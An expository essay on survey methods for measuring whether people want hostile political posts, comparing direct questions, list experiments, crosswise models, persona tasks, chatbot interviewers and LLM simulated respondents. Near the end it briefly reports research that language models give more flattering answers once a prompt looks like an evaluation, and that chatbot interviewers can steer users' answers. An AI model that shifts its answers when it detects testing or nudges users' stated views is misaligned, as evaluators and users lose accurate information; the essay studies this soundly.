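Researchers can test whether complicated instructions create errors by asking about things that almost nobody has experienced. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had received a donated organ or suffered from Chagas disease, a tropical infection. When asked directly, no one reported a donated organ and two people reported the disease, but the crosswise model gave estimates of 8 per cent for the organ and 5 per cent for the disease.

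These errors are false positives, in which the method counts people as having a trait they don't have. Under the old assumption that higher estimates of an embarrassing trait are better, these errors would look like candid answers.

Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, found the same problem among 2,607 students in Germany and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel. The crosswise model's estimates for donated organs, Chagas disease and dengue fever averaged 10.7 per cent. The list experiment did much better. Its average did not differ significantly from zero, although its estimate for donated organs in the Swiss panel was 9.6 per cent. Wolter and Diekmann also cite another list experiment that failed this kind of test, estimating that 12 per cent of respondents had been invited to dinner by Singapore's prime minister.

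One cause of the false positives was haste. In the Swiss panel, two-thirds of the crosswise group spent less than 90 seconds on its six questions, and fast respondents produced more false positives. Another cause was the birthday question. About 20 per cent of people should have a parent born in the first six days of a month, but 27 to 30 per cent said they did. If nobody enjoys insulting posts and 27 per cent answer "yes" about the birthday, a researcher who assumes 19.7 per cent will conclude that 12 per cent of people enjoy them. When Wolter and Diekmann used the measured rates instead of the theoretical ones, the false positives among students were no longer significant.

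Asking about traits that nobody has can reveal a method's false positives, but not whether the method makes guilty people more honest. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) tested both with dice games. They recruited 6,505 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and offered a $2 bonus for a lucky roll. In one game, participants privately predicted the roll and then said whether they had been right, so nobody could catch an individual cheat. Only a sixth of predictions should succeed, so the surplus of winners showed that about 25 per cent had cheated. In the other game, participants had to roll a six on a digital die that recorded the result, and about 5 per cent cheated.

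The researchers then asked people whether they had answered honestly. In the prediction game, only 10 per cent of cheats admitted cheating when asked directly, compared with almost 30 per cent under the crosswise model. But the crosswise model also wrongly counted 10.7 per cent of honest players as cheats in that game and 11.9 per cent in the other. It therefore estimated cheating at roughly 15 and 13 per cent in the two games, although the true rates differed by a factor of five. Two versions of randomised response produced few false positives but didn't make cheats significantly more honest.

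*The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* (Kuhn and Vivyan, 2021) used voting records from New Zealand and London to compare the two methods. When asked directly, 29 per cent of non-voters in New Zealand and 27 per cent in London claimed to have voted. The lists did not reduce these false claims. They also increased the share of actual voters counted as non-voters, by 7.3 percentage points in New Zealand and 6.4 in London, though the London increase was not statistically significant. Overall, the lists classified 7 to 8 per cent fewer people correctly than the direct questions did.

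The usual checks had missed this problem. Both lists passed the test for changed answers, and both gave higher estimates of non-voting, closer to the official figures. But the estimates were higher because of errors about voters, not because non-voters answered more honestly.

Defenders of the crosswise model have replied to some of these criticisms. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, present evidence that its higher estimates don't come merely from random answers. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth*, surveyed 1,946 students about a sensitive traffic behaviour and told some of them to make themselves look good. This instruction severely distorted answers to the direct question but left the crosswise estimates unchanged. This suggests that the model is hard to manipulate, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right, since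 people who answer at random would also produce the same estimate whatever their instructions.

### What careless answers do to an estimate

In both the crosswise model and the list experiment, someone who answers at random counts as half a "yes". A random choice between "same" and "different" gives each answer half the time. On the lists, random numbers average 2 out of 4 and 2.5 out of 5, a difference of 0.5. If a share *r* of people answer this way, the estimate is on average

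(1 − r)π* + r/2

Careless answers pull every estimate towards 50 per cent. If 20 per cent of people answer at random, a true share of zero is estimated at 10 per cent, and a true share of 10 per cent is estimated at 18 per cent.

Random answering does not change the estimate when the true share is 50 per cent, so the error is easy to miss in research on feeds. A survey in which everyone clicked at random would find that half of users want some divisive content, which may also be the true share. A researcher who uses an indirect method should also ask about something no respondent has done, such as posting from the International Space Station. If the method estimates that 10 per cent have done it, its other estimates are suspect.

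Kuhn and Vivyan estimate that between 7 and 14 per cent of their respondents answered the lists carelessly. They also calculate how many people would have to lie when asked directly before a list would classify more people correctly. Under their assumptions, this break-even rate of denial is *r*/(2π*). With 7 per cent careless answers, it is 39 per cent if the true share is 9 per cent, but only 7 per cent if the true share is 50 per cent. A bias of 3.5 points implies the same 7 per cent rate of denial when the true share is 50 per cent, so a list would do only as well as a direct question about hostile posts, even before counting the list's noise.

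The next table combines bias and noise for a survey of 2,000 people with a true share of 20 per cent. It assumes that direct questions underestimate the share by 3.5 points and that randomised response makes nobody more candid, as in the dice games. It also assumes that the other methods remove all dishonesty, but that 7 per cent of people answer the lists at random and 21 per cent answer the crosswise model at random. The 21 per cent is the rate that would explain Wolter and Diekmann's average. The table leaves out the small amount of noise that random answers would add to the lists.

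| Method | Bias (points) | Standard error | Total error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double list | +2.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Direct question | −3.5 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Randomised response with a die | −3.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| List experiment | +2.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Crosswise model | +6.4 | 1.6 | 6.6 |

The double list and the direct question practically tie, and the direct question is much easier to answer. But if as many as half of those who enjoy insulting posts denied it, the direct question's bias would rise to 10 points. Every other method in the table would then beat it except randomised response, which still wouldn't make anyone more candid.

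Some ways of protecting privacy add little or no noise. Blair and colleagues point to secret ballots, screens between the respondent and the interviewer, and recorded questions played through headphones. Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, tested a "ballot-bag" survey in Egypt on irregular migration, a subject on which direct answers are biased. Its estimates were close to those of a list experiment but varied much less. Such methods would have little benefit in an anonymous online survey about feeds, which has no interviewer or bystander.

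### Few posts and many people

An unlabelled task has no dice or harmless statements, but it has a source of noise that surveys usually lack. The researcher samples posts as well as people. Suppose that *n* people see the same *m* hostile posts and say whether they want more like each one. The share of "yes" answers depends partly on who took part, since some people enjoy hostility more than others. It also depends on which posts they saw, since some insults are funnier than others. Finally, particular people take to particular posts, perhaps because a joke is about their own senator. If these sources have variances *P*, *S* and *I*, the variance of the average is

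P/n + S/m + I/(nm)

The last term, the interaction between people and posts, shrinks quickly because every extra person or post adds many new combinations. The middle term depends only on the number of posts.

In an invented example, the variance is 400 squared percentage points for people, 225 for posts and 1,875 for their interaction, which here includes passing whims. These add up to 2,500, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half of the answers are "yes".

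| People | Posts | Variance from people | Variance from posts | Variance from interaction | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 56.3 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.2 | 56.3 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 0.02 | 56.3 | 0.02 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 2 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 400 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

Recruiting a hundred times as many people barely reduces the standard error, while using ten times as many posts cuts it by almost two-thirds. With few posts, an unlabelled task could be less accurate than a direct question with a bias of 3.5 points, even if the task made everyone perfectly candid.

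If ordinary survey software treated the four posts as the only ones that mattered, it would report a standard error of about 0.7 points for 2,000 people, less than a tenth of the real figure. The result would still replicate well if other researchers reused the same posts, because they would repeat the same error.

Nobody has to rate 400 posts to avoid this. If each person sees a different random selection from a large pool, the variance from posts shrinks with the total number of ratings:

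P/n + (S + I)/(nm)

The standard error is then about 2.2 points when 200 people rate four posts each, compared with 7.5 points when 20,000 people all rate the same four. Milli and colleagues had each person rate about twenty tweets from their own feed, so their averages depend little on any single tweet. Kim and colleagues' coin task had only two hyperpartisan posts. With the invented values, if everyone rated the same two posts, the standard error would be at least 10.6 points, however many people took part.

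Adding posts reduces this error only if they represent the content the researcher wants to study. Four hundred posts from a collection of famous political insults would give a precise estimate for famous insults, which people may enjoy far more than ordinary ones.

### Why a persona adds bias

Kim and colleagues grant that leaving categories unnamed "may introduce some noise", and unlabelled posts do introduce some. One person skips a hostile post because it is long, and another picks it because it is about their home town. These effects largely cancel out over many people and posts.

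A persona adds another kind of error because respondents' choices depend partly on their beliefs about someone else. Where those beliefs vary between respondents, they add noise. One participant may imagine the Young Conservative as a brawler and another as a bookworm, but these guesses balance out in a large sample. A mistake that respondents share remains however large the sample is, because each new participant is likely to make it too. For example, most respondents may overestimate how much young conservatives enjoy insults.

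As with questions about the typical user, the bias is

(1 − w)(β − π*)

where *w* is the weight people give to their own taste and β is the share who would choose hostile posts for the persona on the basis of their beliefs alone. With the same values as in the example about the typical user (a true share of 50 per cent, equal weights and a β of 70 per cent), the task again finds 60 per cent, which is 10 points too high. The next table treats each answer as a single "yes" or "no" and compares total error, in points, with that of a direct question whose bias is 3.5 points and a list experiment that works perfectly:

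| People | Direct question | Persona task | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| 2,000 | 3.7 | 10.1 | 4.1 |
| 20,000 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 1.3 |

The list experiment is the least accurate of the three methods in a small study and the most accurate in a very large one. The persona task hardly improves with a larger sample, because almost all of its error is bias.

Even if a persona removed all embarrassment, it would have a smaller bias than the direct question only if the gap between people's belief about the share, β, and the true share were less than |δ|/(1 − *w*), where δ is the direct question's bias. With a bias of 3.5 points and equal weights, that limit is 7 points. Americans misjudge the make-up of the parties by much more than this.

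Using many personas, like using many posts, would average out chance differences, since one description may happen to suggest a hothead and another a peacemaker. A belief that other people in general are more drawn to hostility would remain, because it would affect every persona.

A researcher who knew *w* and β could correct the result by subtracting (1 − *w*)β and dividing by *w*. In the example, this gives (0.60 − 0.35)/0.5, or the true 50 per cent. The division doubles the standard error, from 1.1 to 2.2 points with 2,000 people, so the correction removes bias but adds noise. It also requires a good estimate of *w*. Assuming that *w* was 0.4 would give 45 per cent, and assuming 0.6 would give 53. The error would then be about as large as the social desirability bias that the correction was meant to avoid.

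### Choosing a design for the purpose

In an anonymous survey of a few thousand respondents or fewer, a direct question about a concrete kind of post is usually the best way to estimate the share of a population that wants hostile posts. A double list is worthwhile if the researcher expects a bias well above 3 points and has respondents who will read the instructions. In a country that punishes people for what they read, the bias may be large enough to justify a list even in a small survey. Blair and colleagues add that protecting participants and research staff can justify the loss of precision in any case.

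An unlabelled task is better if the main worry is that people don't recognise their tastes in the researcher's description. Its budget should go towards a large and varied pool of posts before thousands of extra people.

The direct question has a further advantage when comparing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, because any bias the groups share cancels out. With 1,000 people in each group, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 points. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment of the same size needs a difference of more than 20 points to have the same chance, and that one with 3,000 people in total still needs 18.

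Careless answers can also distort comparisons between groups made with indirect methods. If 14 per cent of people in both groups answer at random, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to about 17. If only one group is careless, the method can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 10 per cent of each group enjoy insulting posts, but a fifth of the younger group click at random while the older group answer carefully. The estimates will be 18 per cent for the younger group and 10 per cent for the older group.

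An unlabelled task works well for comparing the parties if both see the same posts, because a post that is unusually funny to everyone raises both averages equally. The number of posts still matters, since some jokes appeal mainly to one party. If the gap between the parties varied from post to post with a standard deviation of 10 points, a study with four posts would have a standard error of at least 5 points, however many people took part.

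List experiments, randomised response and the crosswise model are of no use for designing one user's feed, because they deliberately conceal what each person thinks. A platform can instead ask the user directly or collect their ratings of actual posts. It can't learn how this user differs from other people from those people's ratings alone. With the invented variances above, the user's average rating of hostile posts would have a standard error of 23 points after four ratings, 10 after twenty and 5 after a hundred.

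The platform can make better use of a few ratings by combining them with everyone else's. After four ratings, the best estimate in this example gives 43 per cent of the weight to the user's own average and 57 per cent to the average for all users. After twenty, the user's own average gets 79 per cent. But both averages may be too low if people are embarrassed to ask for hostile posts. Even a hundred ratings would not distinguish a user who rejects every insult out of politeness from one who dislikes insults.

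## Language models as interviewers and simulated respondents

A platform can learn more about a user from a conversation than from a few ratings, and a language model can hold that conversation with every user. Researchers also have models answer surveys in place of users, posing as thousands of invented people. Either approach might seem to avoid embarrassment, since people may not expect a machine to judge them and an invented person has no reputation to protect.

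### Building a feed from an interview

Popowski and colleagues built their interviewer on OpenAI's GPT-5. It asks one question at a time, first about the purpose of the feed, then about topics, and finally about qualities such as tone. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model then writes a detailed description of the feed, which the user can correct. It uses this description to discard irrelevant Bluesky posts and rank the rest.

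The participants, Americans who regularly used Twitter, first described a feed in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to the interview or to writing a second description, with instructions that covered the same points. Afterward, each participant rated the top twenty posts in both of their feeds.

The interview raised the share of posts that people liked from 50 to 56 per cent and cut the share they disliked from 28 to 22 per cent. The written instructions made no significant difference, so the benefit probably came from the exchange itself. But the interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Those interviewed gave lower ratings than the other group even to posts from their first feed, which they had described before the interview.

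The study did not test whether people were candid. Someone who asked for civil posts out of politeness could also rate those posts favourably for the same reason. The wording of the questions could also influence the answers. One question made hostile posts easy to reject by giving "strong political rants about health policy" as an example of what the feed should avoid. Another made them sound fun by offering "full-on spicy takes" as an option for how sharp the humour should be. Participants often repeated the model's suggestions or pasted them in, so the model's wording could determine what they saw.

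Popowski and colleagues suggest that such a system could recommend "nutritious" content, such as posts with less partisan animosity. These recommendations might be good for users, but they would also reveal which answer the interviewer prefers.

### Who is listening when the interviewer is a machine

Whether a language model makes people more candid probably depends on what it replaces. It removes a possible source of disapproval if it replaces a human interviewer, but may add one if it replaces an anonymous form. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites research suggesting that people can be more forthcoming in automated surveys than with human interviewers. It also cites a finding that more conversational chatbots led people to disclose more about themselves but slightly increased social desirability bias.

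According to social reference theory, respondents adjust their answers for an audience that might learn them. When the interviewer is a chatbot, that audience could still be the researcher who reads the transcript, the company that runs the model, or the respondents themselves. Some people may also react to the chatbot as if it were a person.

Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, studied what people reveal when a chatbot interviews them for research. The 188 participants discussed using AI in job interviews, and often gave more identifying detail than the questions required. Some could edit their transcripts freely afterwards, while others also received suggestions from a model that flagged names, places and similar details. The suggestions reduced the identifying details without making the answers less relevant or clear. Free editing sometimes led people to reveal more. The study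 had no human interviewer or form for comparison, so it can't show whether the chatbot made people more candid.

People often say they are comfortable with machine interviewers, though comfortable respondents can still give flattering answers. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents to follow-up surveys were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI as with a person. Fast Company Middle East reports that after one set of AI interviews, half the participants said they would choose an AI again, about 15 per cent would prefer a human, and the rest had no preference. Those who preferred the AI felt it wouldn't judge them.

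Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite preference in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that included a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose this was 4.78 to a doctor in person, 4.23 to a doctor online and 3.85 to a chatbot. The difference between the online doctor and the chatbot was not significant. Many people also seem to have taken the online doctor for a machine. On a seven-point scale, agreement that they had chatted with a machine averaged 5.12 in the online doctor group and 5.92 in the chatbot group. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of meeting in person than about the difference between human and machine interviewers. Patients also have a reason to tell a doctor the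 truth, because they want treatment.

Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, compared job candidates, who have a strong reason to flatter themselves, with similar professionals who weren't applying for a job (159 people in all). Personality scores that a chatbot inferred from open-ended answers were less susceptible to social desirability bias than scores from a questionnaire. However, the chatbot's scores did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. Scores that consist largely of random error would also seem resistant to the bias, because nothing would affect them much.

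A conversation can also change the opinions it is meant to record. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults gave their views on immigration and tariffs, either to an AI that could ask up to three follow-up questions or in a standard survey. The AI drew out more information but may also have influenced what people thought.

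In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,800 participants, chatbots asked people to elaborate and classified their answers during the interview. The answers became more informative, but people tended to agree with the chatbot's classifications, including some wrong ones. Someone building a feed might similarly approve a description that is milder than what they wanted. Showing them posts before they approve the description would help, because they could notice if something they enjoy is missing.

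None of these experiments included questions about hostile posts. A useful test would be to randomly assign people to a human interviewer, a chatbot or a form, and ask everyone the same questions about the same posts.

### Surveys without people

In silicon sampling, a researcher gives a language model a description of an invented person and a survey question, records the answer, and repeats this with thousands of descriptions. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, created 5,441 such descriptions, matching the number of respondents they used from the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES). Each combined eight attributes, including age, race, party and church attendance.

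Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answered ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES). The questions covered racial diversity, gender roles, the economy, drug addiction, climate change, gay marriage, refugees, health insurance, guns and income inequality.

Chapala and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the models' answers were from those of real respondents. For each possible answer, let P be the share of real people who gave it, Q the share of simulated people who did, and M the average of the two. Adding up over all the answers,

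distance = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The distance is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they have no answers in common. If real people split evenly between two answers and simulated people give the more respectable one 80 per cent of the time, the distance is about 0.07. It is the same if simulated people give that answer only 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers also needed a measure of direction. In its simplest form, this is the simulated share of respectable answers minus the real share, which is +0.3 in the first case and −0.3 in the second.

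The researchers counted an answer as socially desirable if it was inclusive or supportive, such as wanting the government to spend more on helping people pay for health insurance. Nine of the ten questions had such an answer. On average, all three models gave the socially desirable answer too often, with gaps of 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini.

On all nine questions, the desirable answer was also the more left-wing one, so the gap could partly reflect a political slant. The question about drug addiction is a better test because left- and right-wing respondents gave similar answers. GPT-4.1-mini still had a gap of 0.30 there, which suggests that a political slant doesn't fully explain the gap.

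### Prompts that helped and prompts that hurt

Chapala and colleagues tried four changes to the prompts. The first reworded questions in the third person ("How would this respondent ...") and made some of them more neutral. The second reversed the meaning of six questions. The third "primed" the models by telling them to value logic and evidence, and the fourth added a preamble that asked for sincerity and promised not to judge the answers. The researchers also tested the third-person wording alone.

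In each cell, the first number is the average change in distance and the second is the average change in the absolute gap. Negative numbers mean the simulated answers moved closer to the real ones.

| Change to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewording | −0.026, −0.065 | +0.005, +0.043 | −0.019, −0.050 |
| Third person only | −0.039, −0.064 | +0.028, +0.029 | −0.017, −0.043 |
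| Reversed meaning | +0.026, +0.012 | +0.121, +0.157 | +0.146, +0.114 |
| Priming | +0.009, −0.051 | +0.015, −0.018 | +0.042, +0.042 |
| Preamble | −0.003, −0.043 | +0.007, +0.020 | +0.043, +0.065 |

With so few questions, most of these averages could be due to the choice of questions. The third-person wording gave the most dependable improvement. It reliably reduced both measures for Llama-3.1-8B and the gap for GPT-4.1-mini. Priming and the preamble reliably made GPT-4.1-mini worse on both measures.

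The effects also varied by question. For GPT-4.1-mini, the full rewording helped most on racial diversity and refugees, where it reduced the gap by 0.16 and 0.15. It also helped on drug addiction, climate change and gay marriage, but worsened the answers on health insurance. On income inequality, the gap shrank but the distance grew. For Llama-3.1-70B, the same rewording widened the gaps on gay marriage and gender roles by almost 0.2.

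Reversing the question about gender roles made the answers much worse for all three models, probably because it changed the subject. The original asked about a man who works while a woman looks after the home, and the reversed version asked about a couple who share both tasks. Reversing the climate change question brought both Llama models' answers closer to the survey results, but this was not a reduction in social desirability bias, because the models had been giving the desirable answer too rarely.

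The rewording worked less well outside the United States. GPT-4.1-mini answered ten questions from another survey as simulated respondents from the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, and the rewording clearly reduced the bias in all three countries on only two of those questions.

Researchers often ask human respondents to be sincere and promise not to judge them, but a preamble of this kind made GPT-4.1-mini's answers more respectable. Chapala and colleagues suggest that telling a model to be truthful or sincere may make the prompt seem more like an evaluation, though they did not test this. Earlier research on personality tests fits this idea. According to Stanford HAI, models gave more likable answers once they had seen enough questions to identify the test. PsyPost reports that asking 20 questions at a time instead of one changed the scores by more than one human standard deviation.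 The much more capable models released since these experiments may respond differently.

### Reading a person's traits from their preferences

A model can also introduce a bias towards socially desirable readings when it interprets what someone else has said. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PACIFIC* by giving Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, 200 computer-generated statements of preference, each meant to express a high or low level of one of five personality traits. The model recognised all of the high levels but only 0 to 40 per cent of the low ones, depending on the trait.

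Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback, which may teach models to treat low scores as bad, even though someone with low openness, for example, may simply prefer routine. They did not test this explanation, and it fits the results for neuroticism badly. High neuroticism means being prone to anxiety, so a flattering model should have missed the high scores and found the low ones, but it did the reverse. A general tendency to answer "high" would better explain the results for statements, since always answering "high" would be right half the time and the model was right 54.5 per cent of the time. But the tendency can't apply to all text, because the model was right 86 per cent of the time when it classified possible answers to multiple-choice questions instead.

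Whatever the cause, an interviewer with this weakness could misread a candid user, so that someone who says they enjoy political fights might get a feed suited to an agreeable person. Popowski and colleagues used a far more capable model, but researchers could still check for such errors by having people compare the interview transcripts with the feed descriptions.

### Why a simulated persona can't validate a human one

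A language model may leave out hostile posts even though it has no reputation to protect. It learned from human writing, which includes polite survey answers, and its developers then trained it to avoid offensive content. Its choices could therefore match those of embarrassed people. If researchers asked a model to choose posts for an invented person called Sam, and it picked as many hostile posts as human participants did, the match would not show that the participants had been candid.

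The usual benchmark, people's survey responses, has the same problem. Suppose again that half of a population wants some divisive content but only 46.5 per cent admit it in a survey. If a new prompt raises a model's estimate from 40 to 46.5 per cent, the estimate matches the survey exactly but is still 3.5 points too low. A prompt that produced the true figure of 50 per cent would score worse. The ANES is also a survey, so the improvements reported by Chapala and colleagues bring the models closer to people's stated views, which may differ from their actual ones.

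A mismatch would be no easier to interpret. If the model picked more hostile posts for Sam than people did, people might have held back out of embarrassment, or the model might have relied on a cruder stereotype of people like Sam. Details of Sam's description other than party and ideology might also make little difference. When Chapala and colleagues examined the eight attributes separately, only those two substantially reproduced the differences between real groups. A simulated 18-year-old independent may therefore respond much like a simulated 60-year-old one.

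Third-person wording works with some models, but probably not for the reason researchers use it with people, which is to let respondents express a taste they would be embarrassed to claim. Chapala and colleagues offer three possible explanations for models: the prompt may seem less like an evaluation, the model may be less prone to agree with the user, or it may switch from playing a role to predicting an answer. None of these explanations shows that a person who chooses posts for Sam in a persona task will reveal their own taste.

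Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and Adjusting Social Desirability Bias in Self-Reported Surveys*, propose correcting human surveys with a language model that estimates how susceptible answers are to the bias and then adjusts them. Researchers could check adjusted answers about voting against official records, but there are no such records of whether people want to see hostile posts.
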